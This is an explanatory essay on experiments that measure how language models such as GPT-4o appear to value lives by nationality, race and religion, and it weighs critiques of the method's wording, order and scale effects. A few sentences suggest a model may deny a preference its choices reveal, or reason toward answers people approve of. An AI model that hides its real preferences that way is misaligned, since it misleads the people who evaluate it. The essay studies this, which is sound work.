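According to a widely discussed claim, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, valued one Nigerian life about as highly as 20 American lives. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reported the experiment behind this claim, but gave a different example, in which GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life. The blogger Arctotherium (2025) read the figure of 20 off the paper's chart of 11 countries, on which Nigeria ranked first and the United States last.

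Mazeika and colleagues present these numbers as part of a value system that emerges in language models as they get larger. Critics replied that the numbers depend mostly on how the question was asked.

### From forced choices to exchange rates

Mazeika and colleagues asked the model which of two states of the world it would prefer, such as saving 600 Christians or saving 500 Muslims from terminal illness. The model had to answer with only "A" or "B". They asked most questions ten times at a temperature of 1, presented the options in both orders and pooled the answers.

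They then fitted a *random utility model*, which accounts for inconsistent choices by letting the value of each outcome vary. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the chance of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1.0 and 0.5 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first with a probability of Φ(0.5), or about 69%. The fit finds the averages and variances that best reproduce the observed choices.

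The next step was to fit a curve for each country that relates utility to the number of lives saved, N:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Here b is the utility of saving one person, and the slope a is how strongly utility responds to the number of people. The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of the numbers of lives at which their curves give equal utility. If both curves have the same slope, the rate is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a). With a slope of 0.3 and a gap of 0.69 between the two values of b, the rate is e^2.3, or about 10.

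The rate therefore depends on both how much the model responds to numbers and how much it favours one country. If the slope in this example were 0.6, the same gap would give a rate of about 3. The exponential also magnifies errors in the gap. At the original slope, a gap of 0.49 gives a rate of 5, and a gap of 0.89 gives a rate of 19.

Some error is likely, because the study compared only some of the possible pairs. In an online forum discussion of the paper, a commenter who had rerun the code noted that the fit sometimes ranked receiving $600,000 above $800,000. A co-author replied that such swaps are normal in noisy data, and that the dollar amounts were often ranked correctly when the team compared every pair.

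### The argument from coherence

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Larger models had more decisive preferences, and a single utility scale predicted their choices more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed cycles. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activations, again more accurately in larger models. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

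This is strong evidence against random answering, which would produce more cycles and choices that a fitted scale could not predict. It is weaker evidence that the model values lives differently by country, because most of the 500 outcomes have nothing to do with nationality and a model can rank those sensibly either way. A model that responded only to pleasant or unpleasant associations of country names would also be coherent.

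Random variation between runs probably explains little of the result, because the author in the forum discussion reported nearly identical exchange rates each time. Answers to a single question can vary much more. When the commenter repeatedly asked GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, to choose between saving a person and receiving $30, its probability of choosing the money was about 60% in some calls and 10% in others. The author did not see this instability, and money was still near the bottom of the fitted ranking.

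Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the form of the questions affected the results. They asked the questions in seven languages, including English, added typing errors, reworded the question, changed the option labels and placed questions after long passages about software. The utilities from these versions correlated strongly for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

However, a high correlation between utilities doesn't guarantee similar exchange rates. Suppose the outcomes are saving 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 people in each of two countries, and the slope is 0.3 under each of two wordings. If the gap between the countries is 0.69 under the first wording and 0.16 under the second, the exchange rate falls from 10 to 1.7, but the two sets of utilities still correlate at 0.95. This is because most of the variation in utility comes from the number of people, which has the same effect under both wordings.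 The robustness checks are therefore good evidence that the general ranking of outcomes is stable, but much weaker evidence for a rate of 10 or 20.

### Order-following as a sign of indifference

Critics soon posted examples in which the order of the options affected the answer more than their content did. Mazeika and colleagues had already averaged over both orders, and they added Appendix G to explain the effect. They argue that some models express indifference by always picking A, or always picking B, when they have to choose.

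Their main example is a choice between a car and a sum of money. GPT-4o picked the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000, and the money in both orders when it was $10,000. When the sum was $3,000, it picked whichever option was labelled A. They also found that averaging over the two orders made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices, across a wide range of models.

Both results show that order matters most for near ties, but a position bias would have the same effects, since a constant bias toward A would decide only the close comparisons and cancel out in the average. GPT-4o also can't be exactly indifferent over a range of amounts. If it picked A in both orders for $3,000 and again for $4,000, the car could not be worth exactly both amounts, so GPT-4o would have a weak preference in at least one of those comparisons.

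Weakening GPT-4o's tendency to choose the first option, for example by changing the labels, would help separate the two readings. Suppose its choices follow the order of the options for every amount from $2,000 to $6,000. If it is indifferent throughout that range, it should still have no steady preference there after the change. If a position bias is overriding weak preferences, the range without a steady preference should shrink. Another test is to let the model declare ties, which an indifferent model should do on the pairs where it had followed the order and on hardly any others.

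Whichever reading is right, the claim about lives depends on the width of this range, which an averaged exchange rate doesn't show. Suppose GPT-4o followed the order of the options whenever the choice was between one Japanese life and anywhere from 2 to 50 American lives. Averaging would put the exchange rate near 10, the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale. A range from 0.5 to 200 has the same midpoint, but it includes one life against one life, so GPT-4o would have no steady preference between a Japanese person and an American.

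### Stating what happens to both groups

The forum commenter also changed the wording. Each option had originally mentioned only the people it would save, and the commenter added that the people in the other option would die.

| GPT-4o's exchange rate | Original wording | Both groups' fates stated |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| American lives per Nigerian life | about 12 | about 2 |
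| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The second row is calculated from the commenter's figures for each country relative to Japan. The groups kept the same order under both wordings, but the rates fell by about three-quarters or more with the changed wording. Even with the original wording, the first and third rates were lower than the roughly 10 in the paper. The commenter read token probabilities instead of sampling answers, which may explain some of that difference.

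The commenter argued that GPT-4o had treated the original question as a choice between two pieces of news. Learning that doctors saved someone in Nigeria from malaria is good news, but learning the same about someone in the United States is more ambiguous, because it suggests that malaria has become a problem there. A model could prefer the first piece of news and still value the two people equally.

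The paper's author defended the original wording, saying that the team had meant to compare states of the world against a normal baseline and that adding "who would otherwise die" had barely changed the exchange rates. The author argued that news of a terminally ill American patient should not be surprising, since people die of terminal illnesses in every country. The author also said that spelling out the deaths changed the states of the world being compared, so their utilities could differ, but agreed that the paper should have been clearer about whether the options excluded each other. The commenter replied that if the original wording already implied a choice between the two groups, stating that choice should not have reduced the rates so much.

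The author's point about different states reasonably defends the fitted utilities. It supports the claim that GPT-4o is "willing to trade off" 10 lives for one less well, because the new wording describes a trade-off. For that claim, a rate of 1.7 is the better estimate.

The results don't establish why the rates fell. The new wording put both groups' names in both options, so any pleasant or unpleasant associations of the names would partly cancel. It also mentioned the numbers twice, which might have made GPT-4o's choices depend more on them. If the slope became about five times as steep, the rate for Christians and atheists would fall from 5.9 to 1.4 with no change in the gap between the groups. Reporting the slopes and gaps separately would show which of them changed. The experiment has no published margin of error, so the remaining 1.4 might not be reliably different from 1.

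### Adding a neutral option

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether the forced choice created the ranking. They asked GPT-4o to compare saving one person from one country with saving one person from another, for every pair of the same 11 countries. One version of the question used a four-point scale, from strongly preferring option A to strongly preferring option B. The other added a midpoint labelled "No preference". They asked about each pair in both orders and repeated the trials three times.

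GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale but chose the midpoint in every comparison on the five-point scale. Khan and colleagues conclude that the ranking was largely a product of the format, not a stable internal preference.

Their four-point result partly supports Mazeika and colleagues, since a second team found unequal valuations using a different scale and a simpler calculation. The neutral answers could also conceal a preference. Mazeika and colleagues had written that GPT-4o may deny favouring any country when asked outright, even though its choices reveal a preference. Training may have taught it that "no preference" is the acceptable answer about the worth of lives, which is also the answer a person hiding a prejudice would give on a questionnaire.

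Khan and colleagues always compared one life with one life, so comparing unequal numbers of lives would be more informative. If the rate of 10 were right, GPT-4o should prefer saving one Japanese person to saving five Americans, even with a neutral option available. Choosing the five Americans would count against that rate. Choosing the neutral option again would suggest that GPT-4o avoids comparing lives by nationality whenever it can, and that no exchange rate describes its answers when a neutral option is available.

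### Other tests of stability

The country experiment was a case study within a broader test of whether surveys can measure a model's cultural values. Khan and colleagues put 180 opinion questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer scale, or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between human answers from 15 countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. They ran the models at temperature zero and averaged three runs, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the shifts.

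In a less direct test, the models judged 600 pairs of job application letters. The two letters in each pair differed in cultural tone, for example individualist against collectivist, and the pairs covered six such dimensions. Rating the letters separately instead of comparing them, asking for reasons first, and changing the model's role between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach each changed the results significantly (p < 0.01) on three of the six dimensions. Changing the number of points on the scale had a significant effect on four.

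Some of these changes were not neutral. Only the hiring manager worked for an organisation "focused on improvement and progress". That description could easily favour letters with a long-term outlook, the dimension that shifted most between roles. Part of the scale effect may come from how answers were scored. "Very likely" was the top answer on the four- and five-point scales and scored 1, but the six-point scale added "Extremely likely" above it, so "Very likely" scored 0.8. Reversing the answer scale is a cleaner test because the question and the possible answers stay the same.

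Khan and colleagues also tried to make the models answer as people from particular countries. With a standard prompt, the average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.1 times the average distance between two countries. An automatically optimised prompt reduced the ratio to 1.9. Predicting a culture's position on some dimensions from its position on a few others worked little better than chance, but this was also true of the human data, so this weakness is not specific to language models.

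These experiments show that a survey result from one format may not hold in another. They don't show that every measured preference depends on format, and Khan and colleagues say that stable preferences may exist in particular circumstances.

### Reasoning and newer models

In the forum discussion, the paper's author said that letting the models reason before answering brings the exchange rates much closer to 1, but gave no figures. The author compared the results without and with reasoning to fast and slow thinking in people, and accepted that the models do not have a single utility function. Some readers concluded that the effect disappears in models that reason, which is more than the author claimed.

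If the result holds, the large rates describe answers that a model gives immediately, in one letter. Those rates still matter because some software uses models this way. For a system that reasons before deciding, the rates measured with reasoning are the relevant ones, though they could understate a preference if reasoning mainly helps the model work out which answer people will approve of.

In October 2025, Arctotherium ran the exchange-rate experiment on newer models, using categories such as race, sex and immigration status. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued saving white people an eighth as much as saving black people and an eighteenth as much as saving South Asians. GPT-5 valued the other racial groups almost equally, but white people only a twentieth as much. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 gave similar results. Only Grok 4 Fast came close to valuing all races and both sexes equally.

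Large unequal rates therefore occur in models from several developers, not only in GPT-4o. But the rerun used the same method, so it doesn't show whether the finding would hold under a different one. It also covered different groups, so it doesn't confirm the ratio between Nigerians and Americans.

One comparison in the rerun suggests how much the wording matters. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" above every other category in the immigration test but ranked "illegal aliens" second to last, above only agents of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. The two phrases refer to largely the same people but express different attitudes. A model might therefore treat them as different information about the situation, but a settled view of how much these people's lives are worth should not depend on which phrase the question uses.

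### Whether the preferences affect what models do

A statement that GPT-4o would trade 10 American lives for one Japanese life sounds like a prediction about behaviour. Another forum commenter pointed out that it might mean GPT-4o would give Japanese lives ten times the weight when comparing charities, or accept ten times as many deaths among American workers as among Japanese ones, but the experiment tested neither. The paper's author replied that preferences about hypothetical cases can be worrying in themselves, just as most of us would be concerned if someone said they hated people from a certain country, even if they hadn't harmed anyone.

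Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested one way such preferences might affect behaviour. They first repeated the utility fitting on seven newer models, with four kinds of outcome: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting various policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and 93.4% of those about nationalities. The ranking is therefore repeatable and predicts choices between pairs of outcomes that were not used to fit it, as long as the form of the question stays the same.

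The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese texts into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The prompts came in pairs, one with an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and one with an outcome from the bottom third. Three judge models compared the two entries from each pair in both orders, without seeing the outcomes.

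| Contrast | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% (95% interval 48.7 to 53.6) |
| Plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% (71.8 to 81.8) |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% (57.1 to 65.7) |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% (35.7 to 45.3) |

The first result comes from 8,400 pairs, and its narrow interval shows that any average effect is small. The other three contrasts are controls, which show that the models could write better or worse on these tasks, that the judges could detect the difference, and that a promised consequence could affect quality.

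Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a preference motivates a model or affects its behaviour in other contexts. The claim about motivation is well supported for writing tasks like these. The claim about other contexts is broader than the experiment, which measured effort and not decisions about people. A doctor may write equally good reports no matter which patients benefit, and still favour some patients when allocating beds. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' donation advice and refusals matched their measured preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

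GPT-4o was not among the seven models. A closer test of the original claim would have a model divide a medical budget between hospitals in different countries, with the same costs and number of patients at each, and then do so again with the countries' names swapped.
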